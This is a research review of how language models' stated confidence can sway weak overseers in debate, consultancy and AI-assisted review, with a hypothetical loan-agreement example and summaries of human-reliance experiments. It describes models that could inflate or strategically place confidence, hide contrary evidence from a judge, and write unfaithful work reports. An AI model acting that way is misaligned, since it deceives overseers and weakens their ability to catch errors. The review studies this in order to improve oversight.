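# Model confidence statements as an exploitable channel in scalable oversight

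## What counts as a confidence statement, and where do overseers meet one?

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that studies how a weaker overseer can supervise a model that knows more or can do more. The problem arises because developers train language models partly on judgments of their output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score a model's answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If those people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, training produces a model that sounds truthful but may not be, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

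A confidence statement is any part of a model's output that indicates how likely the answer is to be right. Examples include "95%", "I am certain", "probably" and even a flat claim with no qualification. A weak judge is a person or model that must rule on work it could not reliably do or check alone. It has to rely on signs of quality in the work, and an expression of certainty is one of the easiest to produce.

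### Debate, consultancy and AI-assisted review

Suppose a bank officer has to decide whether a borrower may sell a warehouse without the bank's consent. The officer has not read the 400-page loan agreement. Clause 14 permits sales below a certain value, including this one. Clause 31, much further on, withdraws that permission for any property that serves as collateral. The warehouse is collateral, so the borrower may not sell it without the bank's consent.

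In debate, two models argue opposing sides before a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. The models take turns making short statements, and a human picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. Because only one can win, each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. In the warehouse case, the model arguing for "yes" quotes clause 14 and adds, "I am certain this settles the matter." Its opponent quotes clause 31 and says that it "probably" overrides clause 14. The officer sees a confidence statement with each quotation, and the stronger statement supports the wrong answer.

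The judge can also be a weaker model, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes in describing the proposal. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a generator writes a solution, a critic argues against it, and a weaker model votes eight times on who wins. If six votes go to the generator, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. A phrase that changes one vote therefore shifts an eighth of the total reward from one side to the other.

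Consultancy removes the opponent. One model argues for one answer, and the judge can question it. Say the officer asks whether any later clause limits clause 14, and the model replies, "No, I am 95% sure." No opponent is there to quote clause 31. How much the officer should trust that reply depends on how the model came to argue for its side. In assigned consultancy, which Michael and colleagues designed as a worst case of RLHF, the experimenter gives the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time. The role calls for a confident tone either way, and a judge who always defers will be right half the time. In open consultancy, which is closer to how people use an AI assistant, the model picks its own answer, so a judge who always defers is right as often as the model is. The 95% might therefore be informative, and the officer has less reason to discount it.

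*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares both forms of consultancy with debate. It also defines open debate, in which one debater chooses a side and the other debater takes the remaining one. In all of these setups, the models write out their reasoning before their argument, and the judge sees only the argument. A consultant could work through clause 31 in its private reasoning, leave it out of the argument, and still report 95% confidence.

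In AI-assisted review, a person rates or checks an output with the help of a model's findings, critique or verdict. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes a simple form, in which a model writes critiques to help people notice flaws they would otherwise miss. In the warehouse example, one model might draft a memo concluding "yes" and a second might review it. The officer's screen then shows "No errors found. Confidence: high (95%)." This confidence statement is about the review of the memo rather than the loan agreement itself, and the officer may assume clause 31 is fine because the review doesn't mention it.

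Displays like this already exist. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people who were checking facts an assistant that could display a line such as "Model Confidence: low (65%)". Anthropic's *Code Review*, a plugin that inspects proposed changes to software, goes further by using the number to decide what the person sees. It scores each finding from 0 to 100 and by default posts only those that score at least 80, so the reviewer never sees a real bug that scores 79. In the hosted version, findings carry a severity tag and neither approve nor block the change, so the person still makes the final decision.

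Overseers probably meet confidence statements most often in the reports that coding agents write when they finish a task. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each of an agent's actions. The report therefore often becomes their main account of what happened. In one case, an agent had to repair a database that was missing tables. It changed the code and reported, "This ensures tables exist." The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new routine was discarding every command it should have run. The report reads as a statement of full confidence, although it never mentions confidence. Yang and colleagues annotated 435 such reports and found that 162 contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or failed to support.

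### Stated confidence and computed confidence

Stated confidence is the part of a model's output that indicates how likely its answer is to be right. The easiest form to study is a number, because a researcher can ask for one between 0 and 100 with each answer and compare these numbers with how often the answers are right.

Confidence is harder to quantify when it is expressed in words. Epistemic markers are phrases that strengthen or weaken a claim, and *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) calls the two kinds strengtheners and weakeners. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) distinguishes further types. Boosters such as "undoubtedly" assert certainty. Factive verbs such as "know" presuppose it, so "I know that clause 14 applies" treats the point as settled. Evidential markers such as "according to Wikipedia" name a source, and can strengthen or weaken a claim depending on the source. None of these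 phrases corresponds to a fixed percentage. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) therefore asks readers for a lower and an upper bound on the confidence each phrase conveys, and represents the phrase as a distribution of probabilities instead of a single figure.

A bare assertion conveys confidence even though it carries no explicit marker. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define the decisiveness of a claim as the probability a reader would give it from the response alone. "Clause 14 permits the sale" scores near the top on that definition. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) applies the same reading by instructing an AI scorer to rate a short, decisive answer without hedges towards 100. An overseer therefore cannot close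 the channel by forbidding talk of confidence, because the model can still make unhedged claims.

Emphatic words such as "clearly" and "obviously" describe how plain the evidence is, while "definitely" and "certainly" describe how sure the speaker is. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists the two kinds separately, though it counts both as boosters. The word list in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) includes stronger cases, such as "Experts agree that" and "This proves that". These phrases imply support that a judge could in principle look for, but a judge who does not look may count the phrase itself as evidence.

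Computed confidence is a measure that an evaluator derives from a model without asking the model how confident it is. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) distinguishes two main kinds. The first uses token probabilities, which a language model assigns to every candidate for the next word or word fragment before producing it. On a question with options A to D, an evaluator can read off the four probabilities and rescale them to add up to one. The second uses repeated sampling, in which the evaluator asks the same question many times and counts how often the answers agree. Jain and colleagues sampled their fact-checking model 50 times, discarded badly formatted outputs, and defined its confidence as the share of the remaining outputs that matched the most common verdict.

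Exact matching fails on free-text answers because two differently worded sentences can make the same claim. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses semantic entropy for such tasks. This method groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the probability spreads across the groups. A wider spread means lower confidence.

Yona and colleagues use one formula to compare a model's computed confidence with its decisiveness, the confidence a reader would take from its wording. Computed confidence is one minus the share of resampled answers that contradict the original, and the faithfulness of a single claim is one minus the gap between computed confidence and decisiveness. Suppose a model answers "1961" without hedging and 8 of 20 further samples give another year. Its computed confidence is 0.6, its decisiveness is close to 1, and its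 faithfulness is therefore about 0.6. The formula doesn't measure whether the answer is correct, so a model that repeats the same wrong year in all 20 further samples has a computed confidence of 1 and can state that confidence with perfect faithfulness.

An overseer usually cannot see any of this. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) note in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people normally have only the model's language to go on. When someone does display a computed figure, as Jain and colleagues did, it looks just like a number the model might have made up. The difference still matters for exploitation, because a model can raise its stated confidence by changing its wording but can raise the agreement among its samples only by changing the answers themselves.

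### Calibration and discrimination

Two separate properties make confidence useful. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so that claims made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how much higher confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones.

Three hypothetical models each answer the same 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A reports 70% confidence every time. Model B reports 95% on 60 questions, of which it gets 57 right, and 32.5% on the other 40, of which it gets 13 right. Model C reports 95% every time.

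| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Expected wrong answers left after checking 40 | 18 | 3 | 18 |

Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Models A and B score zero, the best possible result. Model C's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 25 points in every bin.

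AUC, the area under the curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A gives every answer the same confidence, so its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use this case in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* to warn that calibration does not guarantee discrimination. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better.

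The last row matters most to an overseer. Someone with time to check only 40 answers would check Model B's 40 low-confidence ones and find 27 of the 30 errors. Model A gives no reason to check one answer before another, so 40 checks would find 12 errors on average. Model C's confidence statements are no better for sorting answers, and they also overstate its accuracy. An overseer who accepts anything stated at 90% or more would accept 60 of Model B's answers, 3 of them wrong, and all 100 of Model C's, 30 of them wrong. An overseer who learned that Model C runs 25 points high could subtract the 25 points, but the corrected statements would be the same as Model A's and still wouldn't show which answers to check first.

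### When the channel becomes exploitable

An overseer is right to follow Model B's numbers, so influence on the verdict is not a defect in itself. The channel becomes exploitable when both the verdict changes with the statement while the evidence stays the same, and something pushes the statement away from the truth, whether training that rewards sounding certain or a gain to the model from being believed.

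The damage requires both conditions. Inflated confidence is harmless if the judge ignores it, though that judge also gives up everything Model B offers. The first condition is easy to misread because confident answers may come with better arguments, and a judge who prefers them may be responding to the arguments. Establishing it requires holding the argument fixed and changing only the confidence statement, for example by presenting the clause 14 argument once with "I am certain" and once with "I think".

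A judge who can check the work has evidence to weigh against the statement. Suppose the bank officer and a lawyer both start at even odds on the warehouse and take the consultant's "95% sure" at face value, which moves the odds to 19 to 1 in favour of "yes". The lawyer then reads the agreement and finds clause 31, a discovery 100 times more likely if the answer is "no". The lawyer's odds fall to 19 to 100, or about 16% for "yes", and the lawyer still rules correctly. The officer can only skim, and comes away with a vague sense that some later clause may restrict sales. That impression is perhaps twice as likely if the answer is "no", so the officer's odds fall only to 19 to 2, or about 90% for "yes". Without the consultant's statement, the lawyer would have been at 1% and the officer at 33%, so the statement changed only the officer's verdict.

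The gap widens when the judge depends on the models for evidence. In some of the tasks that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used, only the debaters or the consultant could read the source article, and the judge saw only the passages they chose to extract. A weak judge also has trouble detecting inflated confidence statements, because scoring a model's calibration requires questions with known answers, and the judge doesn't have the answers to the questions where oversight matters most.

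## Do people follow an AI's stated confidence?

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested how people respond to confident human advisers. They presented college students with two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident, giving more extreme estimates. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

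Price and Stone attribute this to a confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. If a stock rises, an adviser who gave it a 65% chance of rising and one who gave it 95% both made the right call. But in the third experiment, the advisers' confidence influenced how many right calls the students thought each had made.

Treating confidence as a sign of knowledge is sensible when the two go together, but it fails when advisers face no penalty for sounding certain. People differ in how much they rely on this heuristic. Palmeira and Heath (2025) found in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, although this difference disappears when the situation is highly certain.

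To test whether people treat an AI the same way, researchers have to separate the effect of its stated confidence from the effect of its answer. The experiments below vary in how well they do this.

### When people see only the phrase

One way to separate the effect of stated confidence from the effect of the answer is to hide the answer. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game with an AI agent. Players saw a question such as "What is the capital of Estonia?" and only the start of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They gained points if they relied on the agent and it was right, lost points if they relied on it and it was wrong, and scored zero if they chose to look the answer up later. The researchers chose the phrases from those that nine chat models from 2022 and 2023 produced most often.

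In one experiment, 50 people played with two agents on the same 30 geography questions. The confident agent used strong phrases and moderate ones such as "I'm pretty sure it's", while the unconfident agent used moderate and weak ones. Players relied on the strong phrases 95.2% of the time and on the weak ones 9.6% of the time. *Relying on the Unreliable* reported similar results from an earlier version of the game, with reliance ranging from 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" to 96% for "I am certain it's".

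The players also rated the agents themselves, although neither agent had shown them any answers. They gave the confident agent 3.35 out of 5 for competence and the unconfident one 2.45, and 74% were willing to work with the confident agent again, compared with 39.8% for the unconfident one. Price and Stone found a similar result with financial advisers.

Players relied on moderately confident phrases 57.4% of the time when the unconfident agent used them, and 52.4% when the confident agent did. (The paper's text gives 54% and 49%, which is the same gap.) For "I'm pretty sure it's" alone, the difference was 20%. A model could therefore gain some extra trust for a moderately confident claim by hedging more elsewhere, though in this experiment the habitual hedging also made the agent look less competent.

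Other features of the conversation mattered much less than the confidence phrase. Players relied on strong phrases 90.1% of the time for college mathematics and 83.3% for law. Adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by under three points. Zhou and colleagues also report a 30% difference in reliance between players who saw the greeting agent as more competent and those who saw it as less competent. Both measures come from the same players, so this correlation doesn't show that perceived competence caused the reliance.

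*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports results from the game with bilingual speakers, 45 for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person answered 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. They relied on strong phrases 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The English figure is far below the 95% in the earlier game, but the phrases and players were different. People in both games relied less on an agent that hedged, though the exact rates clearly depend on the set-up.

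Two of the results matter for oversight. People relied on plain statements such as "The answer is..." more than on strong phrases, so an unhedged claim can be at least as persuasive as an emphatic one. People also relied more on every kind of marker, including hedges, in Japanese than in English, so an accurately translated warning may protect readers of one language less than readers of another.

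Rathi and colleagues estimate how often people rely on confidently worded wrong answers by multiplying the rate at which people rely on a confident phrase by the rate at which a model's confidently worded answers are wrong. For GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, this gives 7.5% in English (66.3% × 11.3%) and 11.7% in Japanese (78.9% × 14.9%). The error rates have surely changed with newer models. The estimate also assumes that people would accept a confidently worded wrong answer as readily as a right one. That holds when they can't see the answer, but a reader who can see it might notice that it is wrong.

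The main weakness of the game as a model of oversight is that the players had almost nothing to go on except the phrase, so it is no surprise that they used it. The bank officer in the warehouse case at least sees the quotation from clause 14.

### When people also see the answer

Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 participants 40 questions each, with a model's answer to every question, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, answered difficult exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

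In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. On the exam questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' confidence, computed from token probabilities, had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. So the probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the wording of the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

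In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and asked for explanations of different lengths. The 179 participants saw different versions of the same answers. Their estimates rose with each step up in stated confidence for all three models. The Bayes factor for each step was above 100, so the data were over 100 times more likely if the wording mattered than if it did not.

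However, most of these versions changed more than the confidence. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 had correctly picked their velocity, but when told to sound unsure, it added that "they may not necessarily have the same direction". A reader who lost faith in the answer may have been responding to this bad argument rather than to the unsure tone. Only the shortest versions varied confidence alone, because they consisted of a single sentence, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Steyvers and colleagues report the effect of wording across all the lengths together, so their main test isolates the effect of confidence less well than the shortest versions do.

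The length of an explanation worked like a confidence statement. People gave higher estimates to short explanations than to single sentences, and the highest to long explanations. But they were no better at spotting errors with long explanations (AUC 0.54) than with single sentences (AUC 0.57). A consultant could apparently seem more reliable by writing more, without stating its confidence.

These participants were weak judges in the sense used here. On the exam questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, but they would have been right 39% of the time with the model's answer.

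Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's computed confidence. There, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. An overseer is often in a better position than these participants, because someone who can reject work or pass it to an expert can benefit from justified doubt without being able to do the work.

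*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered experiment in which an AI system's hedging did improve people's accuracy on medical questions. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made the 404 participants less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy rose because participants accepted fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some.

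Kim and colleagues also tried impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but...". The effects went in the same direction but were weaker and not statistically significant. This is a reason to test the exact wording of a hedge before relying on it, but it doesn't prove that the two kinds of hedge differ, because one effect can be significant and another not even when the real difference between them is small.

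### Does a hedge help people find the errors?

A hedge can lower reliance by making people doubt every answer a little more, or by making them doubt the particular answers that are wrong. Only the second effect is of much use to an overseer.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) separated the two with a puzzle. One partner, the Helper, can see a target pattern. The other, the Worker, has 24 similar-looking pieces and must place the ones the Helper describes. If the Helper asks for "the pink piece" and several are pink, the Worker may pick the wrong one without either partner noticing.

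The researchers took recorded games between a human Helper and a GPT-4.1 Worker. They asked 210 people to read the games from the Helper's side and say whether they would accept each placement. The Worker had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time. Everyone judged the same placements, but each group saw a different version of the Worker's message or had a view of the board.

| What participants saw | How confident the Worker sounded (0–100) | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
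|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 85.5 | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 85.7 | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong placements | 58.5 | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges chosen from the model's own uncertainty | 56.6 | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 83.3 | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, people accepted right and wrong placements at the same rate. When they could compare the description with the instruction, they accepted fewer wrong placements, even though the Worker sounded just as confident.

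Comparing the third row with the second shows the effect of the hedges. The researchers knew which placements were wrong, and added a hedge to about half of those and to none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged placements fell from 59% to 34%, while people accepted almost as many right placements as before. With these well-placed hedges, they did about as well as people who could see the board.

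No working system can identify exactly which of its answers are wrong, so the researchers also tested hedges that a real system could produce. They asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge whenever it spread its probability widely over the pieces. This rule hedged 42 placements, of which 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all placements were wrong, so the rule was hardly better at picking out wrong placements than hedging at random.

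People followed these hedges too. Adding a hedge lowered acceptance from 87% to 49% for right placements and from 57% to 41% for wrong ones. Participants rated the Worker's apparent confidence at 79 out of 100 on the wrong placements that had no hedge. They accepted 62% of these errors, compared with 56% when no placements were hedged.

Taken at face value, that last increase means that a hedge on one answer makes the next, unhedged answer look safer, but the evidence for this is thin. The self-chosen hedges made the Worker sound much less confident than the plain description, but they had no statistically significant effect on how many right or wrong placements people accepted. And when the researchers placed the hedges, people became more suspicious of the unhedged errors as well. It is much clearer that the self-chosen hedges were worse than the well-placed ones, because the gap between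 people's acceptance of right and wrong placements was 27 points smaller with them.

The Worker sounded about equally unsure under both schemes, so a system's general tone is a poor guide to whether its hedges help. People were less likely to accept what the Worker said when it hedged, and whether this helped depended on where the hedges were. A model could presumably exploit this by hedging on its right answers and sounding certain about its wrong ones, though Poelitz and colleagues tested only badly placed hedges, not deliberately misleading ones. Their participants were also judging recordings, so a wrong decision had no consequences in the game.

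### When the interface shows a confidence score

Besides hedges in the text, an interface can convey confidence by attaching a score to the answer or marking its uncertain parts. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared several such displays. Its 192 participants each answered eight difficult medical questions using responses from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. They could follow links or search the web before deciding. Every group saw the same response text.

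One group saw no confidence information. A second saw a single confidence score that the model gave its whole response, and a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning. The fourth saw the words of the response shaded in red, darker for words with lower token probabilities. In the terms used here, the shading showed computed confidence and the other two displays showed stated confidence.

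The shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. If it had helped people find errors, they should have agreed more with the right answers but not with the wrong ones. There was no significant change of that kind, and accuracy was 64.8% with the shading and 65.7% without it. One possible reason is that token probability measures how expected a word is, and a fluent false sentence can consist entirely of expected words. A reader who sees little red may conclude that the sentence has been checked.

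The diagram did not raise agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% in the group given no confidence information, and they clicked fewer links. For an overseer, this could be worse than a small rise in agreement, because people were using the model's account of its own reliability in place of outside evidence.

The single score had no significant effect on agreement, but people may still follow stated confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues compared having a score with not having one, using questions chosen for a balance of high and low uncertainty. If high scores made people agree more and low scores made them agree less, the two effects could cancel out in the average. The researchers did not show the same answer to some people with 95% and to others with 55%, which would test whether an inflated score works. Their displays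 also differed in both format and detail, so the results can't be attributed to the level of detail alone.

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that showing people an AI's confidence can make them more sceptical. In the study, 94 people predicted from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made a first guess, saw an AI system's prediction, and then made a final decision. About half also saw the system's confidence in each prediction.

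The people who saw the confidence scores had lower over-reliance, which Ma and colleagues measured as the share of the AI's wrong predictions that ended in a wrong decision. They also had higher under-reliance, the share of right predictions that ended in a wrong decision. Their accuracy did not differ significantly. Ma and colleagues suggest that the scores made people aware that the predictions were uncertain, so they relied less on all of them.

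This is a counterexample to the claim that displaying confidence always adds to an AI's influence. It makes sense given the scores that people saw. The adviser was a simple statistical model, a logistic regression, whose confidence was well calibrated. On ten of the 20 profiles its average confidence was 90%, and it was right on nine. On the other ten its average confidence was 60%, and it was right on six. A score of 60% let people see that a prediction was barely better than a coin toss, which they couldn't have known from the prediction alone.

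The result therefore applies to honest scores, and an overseer can't assume that inflated scores would have the same effect. Even justified doubt can lead to mistakes. Someone who reversed all ten low-confidence predictions would correct four errors and introduce six.

People's confidence in themselves also mattered. In the same study, participants whose self-confidence matched their accuracy less well tended to over-rely more and under-rely more on the AI. When Ma and colleagues later helped people calibrate their self-confidence, under-reliance fell but over-reliance did not. People can know their own limits without knowing when the AI is wrong, and whether they can learn to discount its false confidence is a separate question.

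### How much of this is the confidence itself?

The comparisons that best isolate the channel keep the answer the same, or hide it, and change only the phrase. In the trivia games, changing the phrase moved reliance from about 10% to 95%. In the puzzle, adding a hedge to a wrong placement that people could partly check lowered acceptance from 59% to 34%. The single-sentence versions in the work of Steyvers and colleagues are also comparisons of this kind. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but the pattern is consistent with people relying on stated confidence most when they have little other information.

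The studies by Ma and colleagues and by Villavicencio and colleagues also hold the answer fixed, but they isolate the effect of showing confidence at all, not the effect of how high it is. The longer explanations in the work of Steyvers and colleagues change the reasons along with the confidence. That makes them closer to what a debater or consultant would produce, but it also means they can't show how much of the effect comes from the confidence.

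The link between a chatbot's stated confidence and people's responses is much weaker in ordinary conversations than in the laboratory. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a person replied to a chatbot's checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them, the person asked for support or disputed the answer, and in the rest the person carried on. After adjusting for topic, length and model, the ratio of people who asked for support to people who carried on was 10% higher after answers with uncertain wording than after other answers. The ratio of people who disputed the answer to people who carried on was 4% higher.

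These are associations, and a hedge may mark a question the user already had doubts about. The records also contain only the next message, so someone who looked the answer up without saying so would count as having carried on. Even so, a small association fits better with most users moving on whatever the wording than with hedges reliably prompting them to check.

Biswas and Lin also counted how often the chatbots invoked an outside authority, such as research, reports or experts. Their word-matching method, which produces a fair number of false positives, found such language in 31.9% of the answers. Only 1.33% of the answers contained a web address, so most of those that invoked an authority gave users no link to check. Users questioned the answers that invoked an authority somewhat more often than the others, so there is no sign here that such language discourages questioning.

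## Can people tell when stated confidence is unreliable, and correct for it?

A judge might learn to discount a model's inflated confidence through experience with the model or from a warning. Experiments have tested both, and the results depend heavily on whether the judge finds out which answers were right.

### Do people notice, and do warnings help?

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people guessed whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. After each guess, they saw an AI's answer with a percentage for its confidence, then made a final decision. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Nobody learned which answers were right.

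After ten practice photographs, participants said whether they thought the AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, below the one in three expected from random guessing. Of those with the underconfident AI, 29% recognised it as underconfident. Most people in both groups thought the AI's confidence was about right.

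Ten photographs are too few to reveal a ten-point gap between stated confidence and accuracy, even to someone who knows the correct answers. The overconfident AI got seven out of ten right when its stated confidence implied eight, but a perfectly calibrated AI would get seven or fewer right about a third of the time. An overseer who checked 100 answers could detect the gap about 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of wrongly classifying a calibrated model as overconfident.

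The participants then judged 30 more photographs. In a second experiment, another 126 people did the same tasks, but during the practice round they read whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, with an example of what that meant. They also learned after each practice photograph whether their decision was right, and at the end how accurate they and the AI had been.

| AI's average confidence | Help during practice | Switched to wrong advice | Did not switch to right advice | Gain in accuracy over first guesses |
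|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (calibrated) | No | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | No | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60% (underconfident) | No | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | Yes | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |
| 60% (underconfident) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |

Li and colleagues call the third column misuse and the fourth disuse. The disuse figures look high partly because they appear to include people who already agreed with the AI's right answer and so had no reason to switch. The differences between groups are more informative. When people had no help, the overconfident AI led them to accept more of its wrong answers but no more of its right ones.

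When warned, about three quarters of people recognised the miscalibration. People with the overconfident AI accepted fewer of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones, so it improved their accuracy no more than before. Their trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the predictions were just as accurate. They had apparently concluded that an AI that overstates its confidence also gives worse answers. The warning may have encouraged this, because its example was an AI that states 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice the actual one.

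An overseer might not want to count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections equally, as accuracy does. If approving bad work is worse than sending good work to an expert, fewer wrong acceptances could justify the extra rejections. But Li and colleagues gave people the warning and the feedback together, so their results don't show how much the warning would achieve alone. This matters because a warning may be the only help available on the questions where an overseer most needs protection.

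### What an exposed error costs

People react strongly when they see that a confident AI was wrong. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a betting game with a simulated question-answering system. Players saw the system's answer and its confidence, decided whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on that decision. The questions had fictional premises, so players couldn't know the answers or look them up. After each bet, players learned whether the system's answer was right.

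At first the system's confidence was useful, ranging from 45% to 85% on right answers and from 20% to 55% on wrong ones. After ten such questions, one group of players saw five wrong answers stated with 70% to 100% confidence, followed by 45 questions on which the system behaved as it had at the start. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no such errors, and correctly judged whether the system was right 78% of the time instead of 89%. Five right answers stated with very low confidence did less damage.

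Players could also bet that an answer was wrong, so a smaller bet meant less trust in the confidence score, not just in the answer. Late in the game, players who had seen five confident errors judged the answers almost as well as those who had seen none (90% against 92%), but they still bet less (5.3 cents against 6.8). In another version, confident errors on mathematics questions also lowered bets on trivia questions, and vice versa, though by only about half as much as on questions of the same type. The correction therefore wore off slowly and extended to types of question on which the system had made no confident errors. People would lose trust in an honest model in the same way if it happened to make several confident errors.

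Human advisers face a similar penalty. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports that an error hurts a witness's credibility more if the witness was confident about it. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes one of the experiments, in which 103 participants judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unsure witness more credible, although the error had nothing to do with the accident.

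The hypothetical Models B and C show why an exposed error is so informative. When they state 95% confidence, Model B is wrong 5% of the time and Model C is wrong 30% of the time. If an overseer doesn't know which of them wrote an answer stated at 95%, finding that the answer is wrong multiplies the odds that Model C wrote it by six. If nobody checks the answer, the odds don't change, because both models stated the same confidence.

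MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about a source's calibration. If so, a confident adviser starts with an advantage and keeps it until someone reveals an error. Sah, Moore and MacCoun tested this in *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013) with fictional advisers who estimated people's weights from photographs. In the first study, the confident advisers claimed 95% confidence on average and the unconfident ones 30%. The 184 participants saw the true weight after each of the first five photographs and gave low credibility ratings to advisers who had been confident and wrong.

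In the second study, where feedback was unavailable or costly, confident advisers kept their influence whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested people were in buying data on the adviser's past performance, so inflated confidence can discourage people from checking whether it is justified.

### What happens when nobody reveals the answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of feedback in conversations that closely resemble assigned consultancy. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to defend a particular answer. Depending on the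 group, the model defended the right answer to all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

The first experiment (123 people) showed participants the right answer after each conversation, and the second (128 people) did not. In both, the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 people to see the right answers or not, and the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. The table shows how often the model persuaded people on the fifth question.

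| Participant's view of the fifth question | Right answers shown | Model right on all four earlier questions | Model right on two | Model right on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
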